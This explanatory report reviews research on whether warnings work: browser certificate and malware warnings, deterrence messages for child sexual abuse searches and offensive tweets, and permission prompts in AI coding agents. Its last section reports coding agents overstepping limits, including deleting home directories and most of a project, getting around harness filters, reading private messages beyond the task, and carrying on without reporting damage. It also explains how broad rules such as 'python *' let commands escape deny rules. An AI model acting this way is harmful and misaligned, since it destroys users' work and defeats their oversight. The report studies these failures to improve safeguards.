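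Respondents rated an attack as more likely to succeed during online banking than while watching films, so they had some sense of when a warning deserved attention, but this was equally true for every warning text. In the field experiment, almost all of the gain in adherence came from the layout, which added no explanation of the threat. People obeyed the new warning more often, but there is little sign that they did so because they understood it. Felt and colleagues had aimed for understanding, with adherence as a fallback, and they say they failed at the first goal.

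This matters because the layout also pushes people away from harmless pages. The statistics didn't show which warnings came from real attacks, so nobody could check whether adherence rose for those. If one certificate warning in 1,000 is genuine and the redesign raises adherence by 25 points with or without an attack, then for every million warnings, another 250 users escape an attack and another 249,750 abandon a harmless page. At 50 cents per abandoned visit, the redesign pays off only if an attack does at least about $500 of damage. If one warning in 10,000 is genuine, the threshold is about $5,000.

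These numbers are invented, and they omit one benefit. Site owners who lose visitors to a certificate warning have a reason to fix their certificates, and each one who does removes a source of false positives. Google's researchers hoped for this effect. The calculation also leaves out users who switch from Chrome to another browser to open the page. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants asked to switch because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past. Felt and colleagues had no direct way to count such users, so they watched Chrome's help pages for complaints and had found none from people unable to find the link.

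### How the brain responds to a repeated warning

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a repeated signal. Akhawe and Felt saw behaviour consistent with it in their Chrome data. Users bypassed 81.8% of warnings for the most common certificate error, an issuer the browser didn't recognise, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But users may click quickly either because they have stopped noticing the warning or because they recognise it and have decided that it is wrong.

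Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University tried to observe the loss of attention more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), they reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later exposures.

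The theory behind this work is that the brain forms a model of something it has seen and automatically compares what it sees later with that model. If the two match, the brain responds less and relies on the model. A warning that looks different each time, which the researchers call polymorphic, should match less well and hold attention longer.

A single session can't show whether attention returns after a night's rest, so the group repeated the experiment over a five-day working week. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 and lost one because of a scanner fault. Each of the other 15 lay in the scanner at the same time every day while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 20 warnings that never changed and 20 that appeared in four versions: one with an added symbol, one with a red background,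 one that jiggled and one that grew. Every warning appeared four times a day for three seconds, among images of ordinary software, and participants rated how serious each one was. Some of the software images were new each day, so the researchers could distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

Attention fell within each session and across the week. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, the fuller account by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), reports that the average number of fixations (times participants' eyes came to rest on an image) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Some attention came back overnight, but too little to stop the decline. The first viewing of a warning each day drew about 0.37 more fixations than the last viewing the day before. The scans showed overnight recovery up to the fourth day but no significant recovery on the fifth. Participants habituated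 more slowly to the changing warnings but did not show a larger overnight recovery with them.

Vance and colleagues conclude from the scans that habituation is automatic and that users aren't being wilfully careless. That reasonably describes what happened to attention, but participants in the scanner had nothing to lose and nothing to decide beyond the rating. They also saw 160 warnings a day, far more than most people see. Less attention doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision, since someone can recognise a warning at a glance and still leave the page.

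### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* therefore measured what people did. The researchers built an app store and asked students to use it on their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from a list of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four of the possible permissions were alarming: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data.

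The students had clear reasons to refuse these apps. They had instructions not to install any app that requested one of the four permissions, and they had to pass a quiz on the list before they started. They believed the store had no connection with the researchers and might contain unsafe apps. They knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many of the risky apps.

Of the 134 students who began, the analysis included the 102 who took part for at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, and 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings contained a risky permission. One group saw a warning that always looked the same, although the permissions listed varied. For the other group, the warning's appearance changed each time, using 16 designs, half of them animated.

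| Warning | Students | Adherence at start | Adherence after three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed appearance | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 47 | 87% | 76% |

In the statistical model behind these results, each fixed warning a student saw lowered the odds of rejecting the next risky app by about 2.7%, compared with about 1.2% for each changing warning. These small effects build up, because an average student saw 71 warnings in three weeks. Starting from odds of about eight to one in favour of rejecting a risky app, 71 reductions of 2.7% leave odds of about 1.2 to one. Adherence therefore falls from 89% to 54% in the model, close to what happened. Students' behaviour also showed recovery, as a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that they would reject the next risky app.

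The researchers controlled the risky apps, so none did any harm, and the students may have learned that the danger never materialised. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet adherence held up much better when the warning's appearance changed. Both groups also started at 87% adherence, so the changing designs were not simply more frightening from the beginning. Changing the appearance prevented 21 points of a 32-point decline, which suggests that seeing the same design repeatedly caused roughly two-thirds of it. The remaining 11 points could be due to habituation that the new designs didn't prevent, students learning that nothing bad happens, or students getting tired of the task.

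### Ignoring warnings, or ignoring false alarms

These results allow two explanations for a high bypass rate. People may stop noticing any warning they see often enough, or they may notice it but have learned that this kind is usually wrong. What a designer should do depends on the explanation, because changing a warning's appearance might restore attention but won't make the warning more accurate.

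On the second reading, a user should leave when p × H is greater than V, where p is the chance that a warning is genuine, H is the damage an attack would do and V is the value of the visit. With the earlier figures of $500 for an attack and 50 cents for a visit, leaving makes sense only if more than one warning in 1,000 is genuine. Someone who follows this rule will obey nearly every malware warning and may bypass most certificate warnings, which is roughly the pattern in the 2013 data.

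But the user's decision depends on how accurate the warning seems. Almuhimedi and colleagues examined 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014, presumably nearly all genuine. Users bypassed 25.4% of them on sites they had visited before and 13.1% on sites they hadn't. In an accompanying survey of 1,397 people, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can compromise reputable sites. Familiar sites may also be worth more to users, which would raise V and make bypassing more likely.

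People may bypass warnings less often when another source confirms them. In February 2013, attackers compromised an advertising network, and malware warnings appeared on popular sites including YouTube. Some news outlets advised people to heed them. The bypass rate fell from 15% to 8% and returned to 15% when those warnings stopped.

But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Google's new layout nearly doubled adherence in the experiment without making certificate warnings any more accurate. In the app store, adherence fell even though more than a third of the warnings listed a permission the students knew they should refuse.

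How often people see a warning probably explains part of the difference. Google's statistics suggested that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, and adherence to the new design hardly changed over four months. The students saw almost five warnings a day, and with the fixed design their adherence dropped by more than a third in three weeks. Habituation may therefore be a serious problem only when warnings are frequent. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for this. It surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, as they encountered real warnings, about why they had obeyed or ignored them. Their reasons varied and depended on the context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated.

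Browser data makes it hard to separate the effects of false alarms from those of repetition, because the two tend to occur together. A site with a faulty certificate sets off a warning on every visit, so the people who see the most warnings also see the most false ones. A clean test would vary the number of warnings and their accuracy independently. Changing how long the browser remembers a user's decision comes closer to this. *A Week to Remember* (2016) compared six such policies in a field experiment lasting several months and found substantial differences between them. But a longer memory still changes both the number of warnings and their accuracy, because the repeat warnings it removes are mostly ones the user already considers false.

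Removing those repeated warnings is worthwhile under either interpretation. Weinberger and Felt argue that repeatedly showing people a warning they believe is false undermines trust in the browser without making them more secure. They also point out that if the browser never asks again, one mistake becomes permanent.

Google has applied this reasoning to a new warning for public websites that don't encrypt the connection. Warning on every visit would be disruptive, so Chrome warns only when the user hasn't visited the site before or hasn't visited it recently. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google planned to make this the default for all Chrome users in October 2026. The trial results don't include how many people heeded the warnings, so they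 don't settle which reading is right. They do show that a browser can keep such warnings rare, at least compared with the 24 or so that students in the app-store experiment saw each week.

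## Warnings shown at the moment of a harmful search or post

Browser warnings mostly interrupt people who are doing nothing wrong. Some websites instead show warnings only to users who seem about to harm someone else, for example by searching for sexual images of children or posting an insult.

Google, the file-hosting service Mega and other platforms work with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity, on warnings for people who look for sexual images of children. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* reports that users triggered more than 70 million of these warnings in two years.

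### The warning and chatbot on Pornhub

In February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub began warning people in the UK whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of banned terms, which had more than 28,000 entries according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. The warning refers users to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's anonymous advice service. In March 2022, a simple chatbot called reThink began appearing with the warning. It gave prewritten answers and had buttons that led to the same service.

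Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, analysed data up to the end of August 2023 for the Internet Watch Foundation, which operated the chatbot in partnership with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Aylo. They put the total at 4.4 million warnings. This is probably too low, because the records from before the chatbot have gaps and the total uses Aylo's count of 2.2 million for the chatbot period, while the Internet Watch Foundation counted almost 2.8 million.

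The researchers had records of 2.18 million browsing sessions with at least one warning, covering the year from May 2022. Almost 82% of these sessions had only one. Users typically stayed on the site and watched other videos. About 0.15% of the sessions had eight or more warnings, and the share of banned searches in those sessions was not significantly lower at the end than at the start.

The 82% figure is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because the study had no comparison group that searched without a warning. Some people would have made only one such search anyway, especially as the list included ambiguous terms. Each session also covers only what one browser's cookie recorded, so someone who switched to a phone or a private window would start a new one. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as 82% of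 2.8 million users, but it is 82% of 2.18 million sessions.

Banned searches also became a smaller share of all searches on Pornhub in the UK between July 2021 and August 2023. Scanlan and colleagues compared three Julys:

| Month | What users saw after a banned search | Banned searches as a share of all searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
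| July 2023 | Reworded warning, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The share fell by about 20% in the first year and was 9% higher when the chatbot was off. Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced searches, but accept that other factors may have contributed. The comparison is imperfect because the months are a year apart and the wording of the warning changed twice in May and June 2023. After the chatbot returned that August, the share did not differ significantly from the period with only a warning, though the August data cover just four weeks. Aylo also keeps updating its list of banned words, and users who learned to avoid those words would have lowered the count while still looking for the same material. The researchers had no data from before February 2021, so they couldn't measure the effect of the original warning.

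Few people sought help during the chatbot period. Users made 1,656 requests for information about Stop It Now, or about one for every 1,700 times the chatbot appeared. The chatbot led to 490 visits to the service's website and at least 68 calls or online chats from 46 people. This still mattered to a small service, since the chatbot supplied around 20% of new visitors to the charity's website. However, requests declined faster than chatbot sessions. The helpline's hours probably limited contact, since the chatbot was busiest at 10 p.m. and the helpline closed at 9 p.m. or earlier.

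### The decoy-site experiments

In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't. They set up a working bodybuilding website, advertised it to Australian men aged 18 to 30, and placed adverts on it for a fake pornography site called "Just Barely Legal". For legal and ethical reasons, the fake site claimed to show young-looking adults, as a stand-in for illegal material. Between November 2017 and April 2019, 419 people clicked on the adverts without knowing they were in an experiment.

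A control group went straight to the fake site's entrance page, while the others first saw one of four full-screen warnings. The researchers then counted how many people in each group clicked "enter". The wording of the warnings appears in a review by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime prevention programmes.

| Message | People | Share who tried to enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
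| None | 100 | 73% |
| Police may use IP addresses to track users | 81 | 51% |
| Viewing may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| The material may lead users to become aroused by children | 74 | 51–62% |
| The people shown may suffer long-term distress | 65 | 51–62% |

The 51% for the police message is calculated from its published odds ratio. The ranges for the two messages about harm are based on the overall results, in which between 38% and 52% of each warned group turned back and the police and legal messages worked best. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that the effects of the harm messages were not statistically reliable.

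Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of deterrence than the Pornhub data, but it doesn't fully explain why people turned back. Every warning began with the same sentence about the women looking younger than they were and added a screen to dismiss. Without a group that saw a neutral screen, the experiment can't separate the effect of the threat of arrest from the effect of being interrupted.

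A second experiment on the same bodybuilding site advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, report that 528 people clicked the advertisement. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who first read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38% of those who saw that text with an animation of an arrest. The difference between the two warnings was not significant.

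Nearly all the deterrence happened at the warning itself. Of the people who continued past it, about 80% then clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached the same page, presumably because the warning had filtered out the less committed. Interviews in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* fit this pattern. Most of the offenders interviewed had never seen an online warning, and those who had either ignored it ("I carried on") or closed the page. But interviews with offenders can't include people whom a warning stopped from offending.

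### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

The same approach can work on less serious behaviour. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) ran a randomised experiment on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks in early 2021. When someone in the treatment group tried to send a reply that Twitter's software scored as offensive, Twitter displayed the text in a box and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send, edit or delete the reply. The control group did not see the box.

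Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and three were worse. In 18 revisions, the user had merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and in 23 the text was essentially the same. Overall, about 17% of prompts led to a cancelled or milder reply.

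The treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. This reduction is much smaller than 17% mainly because the prompt appeared for only about a third of the offensive replies that users wrote, presumably in part because nobody could receive more than two prompts a day. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

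Some of the effect lasted beyond the prompt. About 13% fewer people in the treatment group than in the control group wrote a fifth offensive reply. But Katsaros and colleagues measured offensiveness with the same software that triggered the prompt, so a user who learned to hide insults from the software would count as having improved.

### Changing the message on search engines

Google has shown a notice above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. In February 2025, it replaced a notice about reporting illegal material with one that described the consequences of looking for it and linked to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions in nine countries that got the new notice with sessions in five countries that had none. The change reduced the share of sessions with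 another such search by an estimated 3.8 percentage points. Users clicked a help link in 0.73% of sessions.

The estimate measures the benefit of a better notice over an older one, so the effect of having any notice could be larger. It also depends on the assumption that the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption was less secure for two weeks in March, when the arrest of a former politician in Denmark probably led many people there to search for news about the case. Google's software classified some of those searches as attempts to find the material.

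Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, which people reach with software (Tor) that hides their identity and location. Ahmia blocks searches that contain banned terms and shows a page about an anonymous self-help programme instead. After a redesign in September 2025, the share of these pages where someone clicked through for help rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. On seven days when Ahmia chose the message at random, every message with a persuasive argument got more clicks than a neutral one. The most effective message said that searching for and viewing child sexual abuse images adds to the harm done to children.

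However, the new messages had no detectable effect on the number of banned searches. A warning can evidently lead more people to sources of help without measurably reducing the behaviour that triggers it. The click rate may also have been high partly because the page offered users little else to click on.

### Why these warnings may work better than routine ones

A targeted warning takes no time from most users. On Pornhub, fewer than one session in 500 triggered a warning. Showing a ten-second warning in every session on a site with three million sessions a day would take up more than 8,000 hours of people's time daily. Pornhub's warning appeared at most about 7,000 times a day, which would take up less than 20 hours at ten seconds each.

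Because the warnings are rare, most users also have little chance to get used to them. In the Twitter experiment, 63% of users wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt. Users who received several prompts became more likely to send their replies unchanged, so warnings can still lose some of their effect on the people who most need deterring.

Accuracy probably helps too. Before the Twitter experiment, human reviewers judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic. Users therefore have much less reason to dismiss that prompt as a mistake than they do a browser's certificate warning. Pornhub's list of terms was less precise, and its false positives could do more harm than a few seconds' delay. One user told the chatbot that they had searched for "child" by accident. Some people called the helpline in a panic, afraid they were on a watch list or would go to jail.

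These warnings also appear just before the user acts, when it is still easy to stop. This may make them more effective than general advice, such as a yearly course, but none of these studies varied the timing to test that.

A message about arrest gives users a personal reason to stop, when otherwise the harm would fall only on strangers, as in Herley's account of security advice. This may be why the police and legal messages did best on the decoy site. Such a threat is less believable on Tor, where tracing users is much harder.

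Fear of detection can't fully explain why warnings work, because Twitter's prompt contained no threat. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a third decoy experiment, with 474 men, that compared threats with offers of confidential help. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that both kinds of message turned away similar shares of people.

### What the studies could not see

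None of these studies followed people to other sites. Umbach and colleagues point out that in Google's logs, someone who gives up after the notice looks the same as someone who closes the page and opens Tor. The decoy experiments recorded only whether people tried to enter one fake site. Twitter's data would not include an insult that someone cancelled and then sent on another platform.

How much this matters depends on what people find elsewhere. On the decoy site, the legal warning turned away an extra 25 people in every 100. Suppose 10 of them gave up and 15 went to another site. By the formula used earlier, total harm still falls if the other site is less than 67% more harmful than the first.

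For child sexual abuse material, that is a real possibility. Aylo told the evaluators that human moderators review everything on Pornhub before publication, so a banned search there may lead to little illegal material even without a warning. Someone who moves to a site without moderators could find far more. But many people who saw the warning stayed on Pornhub. Sessions that began with a banned search included about as many videos as other warned sessions, which suggests that many of these users settled for legal material, though they could also have had another site open at the same time.

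Ahmia's longer record is just as ambiguous. Searches there for child sexual abuse material fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while total searches doubled. The filters and warnings may have discouraged people, or people may have learned that Ahmia wouldn't find what they wanted and used something else. Studies of age checks have measured movement between adult sites, but the warning studies had no data on movement between services. Umbach and colleagues recommend that platforms introduce future warnings through randomised trials. Trials would give a better estimate of how many searches a warning prevents on one service, but researchers would still need data from other services to know how many people had stopped looking.

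## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before an AI coding agent runs it. These agents write and run software on the developer's own computer, where a bad command can delete files or leak passwords. An agent may ask the same developer for approval a hundred times a day, usually for something harmless. By contrast, most people never see the warnings on Pornhub or Twitter, because Pornhub shows them only after a suspicious search and Twitter only after an offensive draft.

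Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default. New interactive sessions now normally start in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Developers can still switch back to the prompts by choosing Manual mode.

### What happens when the agent wants to run a command

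The model behind Claude Code can't run anything itself. It writes a request to use a tool, such as one that edits a file or runs a command, and an ordinary program called a harness decides whether to carry it out. Suppose the agent has fixed a bug and wants to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode works like this:

1. The harness compares the command with rules that the developer or employer has saved. It looks first for a rule that denies the command, then for one that requires a prompt, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match.
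2. If no rule matches, the harness checks a built-in list of commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder. Those run without a prompt.
3. Otherwise the agent stops. The developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?"
4. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves a rule that allows it in later sessions on the same project. "No" stops the agent, unless the developer adds a comment, in which case the agent reads the comment and carries on with the task. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode.
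5. The harness passes the result to the model, which chooses its next action, and the cycle starts again.

The asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so `npm test *` covers every command that begins with those two words.

Developers can also skip nearly all the prompts by starting Claude Code with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns on bypass mode. A dialog first requires them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does, and it doesn't appear again once they accept. Anthropic says to use this mode only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't damage the host computer. Rules that deny a command still apply, and the harness still shows a prompt before a few drastic actions, such as deleting the user's home directory. By November 2026, developers could turn off the prompt for those deletions too, with a setting called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

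### Why allowing Python allows nearly everything

Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Developers can write much broader rules by hand. The rule `git log *` covers only the command that displays a project's history, but `python *` covers any Python program.

Python is an interpreter, so it runs whatever code it receives. If a rule allows any command that begins with "python", an agent can write a script that deletes a folder and run it with `python cleanup.py`, and the harness will let it through. The same script could copy passwords to a server or start another program that the developer would have refused.

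A second rule that denies the usual delete command, `rm`, wouldn't help much. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that Python has its own function for deleting files, and that many other commands have the same effect. Command rules check the text of a command, which often doesn't reveal what the command will do. Anthropic evidently agrees about Python, since Claude Code's auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the commands they cover go to the reviewing model.

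### What Claude Code's users do

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the share of prompts that users accept as 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put it at 97% and added several other figures:

| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Single permission requests that users rejected | 3% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
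| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The share of users with a handwritten allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and very broad rules were common. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. Either kind of rule allows almost anything. The wording suggests that these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one this broad. If they are shares of the people with rules, about half of them had a rule this broad, which is 24% of active users.

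The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines stopping the prompts for a command such as `npm test` with turning off all prompts, which gives up much more protection. The 25% also includes an unknown number of sessions in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable.

The rise from 93% to 97% may not mean users became less careful. Neither account describes the sample behind its figure, and the agent may have made fewer bad requests as the models improved. Anthropic also argued in both accounts for replacing prompts with auto mode, so it had a reason to choose figures that make prompts look ineffective.

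Users hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

The approval rate alone can't show whether users click through permission prompts by reflex. Anthropic thinks a 97% rate suggests that many do, and that may be true. For example, though, two developers could each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for commands that a careful developer would refuse. One refuses those 10 and 20 harmless commands. The other approves those 10 and refuses 30 harmless commands, perhaps after changing their mind about the task. Both have approved 97% of the prompts, but only the first has prevented any harm.

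The useful figure is the approval rate for dangerous commands, and ordinary usage data don't show which commands those were. (Anthropic has since measured it in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command.)

Approval rates also depend on how often the agent oversteps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved about 73% of them, and blocked only 59.6% of the ones that went too far. They may have paid more attention than Claude Code's users, but they also had far more actions to refuse.

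Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and suggests changes before it edits anything. Plans are written in ordinary language and concern what to build, which developers have opinions about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

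This comparison is imperfect, though. The option for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", so many rejections are probably requests for a better draft rather than responses to danger. Plans also come up less often than single commands and are more likely to contain something the user wants changed. The contrast suggests that people can review an agent's proposals when the question is worth their time, but it doesn't show that they would catch more dangerous commands if the prompts looked like plans.

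Some users who stop approving each step may still watch the agent and interrupt it when needed. Anthropic found that more experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work it does after one instruction), compared with about 5% for new users. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow or doing too much. Interrupting the agent also can't undo a deletion it has already made.

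### What developers say about their own habits

Two independent surveys from late 2026 asked developers directly about permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could describe more than one habit, so the answers overlap.

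| Habit | Share of 107 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The interviews suggest why attention declines. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Students in the app-store experiment similarly rejected fewer risky apps as the warnings repeated. A third participant often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating past approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because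 the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

Some 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. Both figures rely on people's own accounts of what they would do, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts, social media and Reddit. Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share who have become less careful.

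Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). The overall figure was nearly the same (61%) among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people finished the survey suspiciously fast, so the sample may not represent developers in general.

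Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it by checking requests more closely or using other safeguards, although the researchers had expected they might. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

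Both surveys suggest that developers give more of their limited attention to requests that look dangerous. This is a sensible way to handle a hundred prompts a day, but only if developers can recognize the dangerous requests by how they look.

Permission prompts often don't show what the user is approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine way to install software. Approving it authorises all the code in that file, but the prompt doesn't display that code, so a developer learns little more by reading the prompt carefully than by glancing at it.

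Showing developers more informative material might help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Those developers may be more careful in general, but carefully reading the generated code as a whole was not associated with fewer such approvals.

### The 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

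Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 tools, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). In 158 reports, the agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

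Some of the accidents began with tiny errors. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Among the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused a loss that the user couldn't fully recover from. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

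The researchers traced each report to causes in the model, the harness or the user's review, often more than one:

| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
| --- | --- |
| Model, for example a wrong action or an ignored instruction | 168 |
| Harness, for example a filter that the agent got around | 218 |
| User review | 105 |
| – of which, actions approved automatically | 80 |
| – of which, a prompt that didn't explain the effects | 31 |

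User review was a factor in just over a third of the reports. Among those, automatic approval was much more common than an uninformative prompt. This fits the idea that people suffer more damage after turning prompts off than after misreading them. But users who approved a bad command may be less willing to report it publicly than users whose agent went wrong unsupervised.

The reports also can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows what share of all agent work ran that way. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in mid-2026. The similarity of these figures doesn't establish that bypass mode added little risk, because the reports cover many tools over two years, some describe no actual harm, and people may have reserved bypass mode for work they considered safe.

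The study is more useful for showing how friction leads people to remove protection. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some tools confine commands to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but sandboxes also block legitimate work such as running tests. The tool then asks to run the command again outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, some users disable the sandbox entirely, which leaves them with less protection for later tasks.

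### What the prompts cost in time

Users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In a typical session, they give about four instructions, each of which sets off around 10 actions. If a developer has five sessions a day and half of the actions need approval, they get about 100 prompts a day, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of "dozens or hundreds" of decisions.

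Yan's participants spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. At that speed, the developer spends 13 minutes a day on prompts, or 66 minutes a week, which is 5.5% of their time with the tool. If their time is worth $60 an hour, the prompts cost $66 a week.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous commands the developer catches. The next table assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, so one appears about every two weeks. The 60% catch rate in the middle row is close to the rate at which Yan's participants blocked unwanted actions, and the other two rates are invented.

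| Seconds per prompt | Cost per week | Dangerous commands caught | Damage per command at which prompts break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $17 | 5% | $667 |
| 7.9 | $66 | 60% | $219 |
| 30 | $250 | 90% | $556 |

A developer who glances at each prompt for two seconds spends the least time but gets the least protection per hour, because glancing catches almost nothing. Reading every prompt for 30 seconds catches more dangerous commands than the other approaches but takes more than four hours a week. In the middle row, the prompts save as much time as they take if a dangerous command would destroy about half a day's work. If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher.

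The middle row is probably optimistic for coding. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions of everyday actions, and shell commands take longer to understand. The participants also made only 18 decisions, too few to show what happens to attention after several hundred.

Narrow allow rules improve these numbers. If half the prompts are for commands that are never dangerous, allowing only those commands halves the cost without allowing any more harm, and the break-even damage in the middle row falls to $110. A rule for `python *` might remove as many prompts, but it would also let some dangerous commands run without one.

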